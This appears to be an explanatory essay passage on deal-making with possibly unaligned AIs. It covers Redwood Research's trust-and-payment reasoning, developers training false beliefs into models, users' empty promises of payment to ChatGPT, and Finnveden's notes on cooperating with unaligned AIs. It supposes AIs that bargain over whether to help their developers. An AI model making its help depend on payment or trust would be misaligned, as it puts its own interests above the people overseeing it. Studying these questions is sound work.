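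Redwood Research sees the larger problem on the human side. The AI has to decide whether to help before anyone pays it, so it is now in the driver's position and the developers are in the traveller's. If the payment costs humans 1 percent of what the AI's help is worth to them, they have reason to be people who pay as long as the AI is slightly more likely to trust honest developers than dishonest ones. Specifically, q0 must be less than 99 percent of q1.

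Developers can undermine this by training false beliefs into their models. The better they are at it, the harder it is for an AI to tell a real offer from a fake one. Everyday dishonesty may also do harm. In 2024, some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying. *If Anyone Builds It* condemns this practice, even though it expects a superintelligence to break its own promises.

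Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests offering AIs some things in the short term and long-term help with whatever harmless things they want. A comment on it warns that a company cannot come close to guaranteeing that help, because it may not have the power to deliver it when the time comes. An AI that reads such a company accurately would see that its intentions are sincere and still have good reason to doubt that the help will come.
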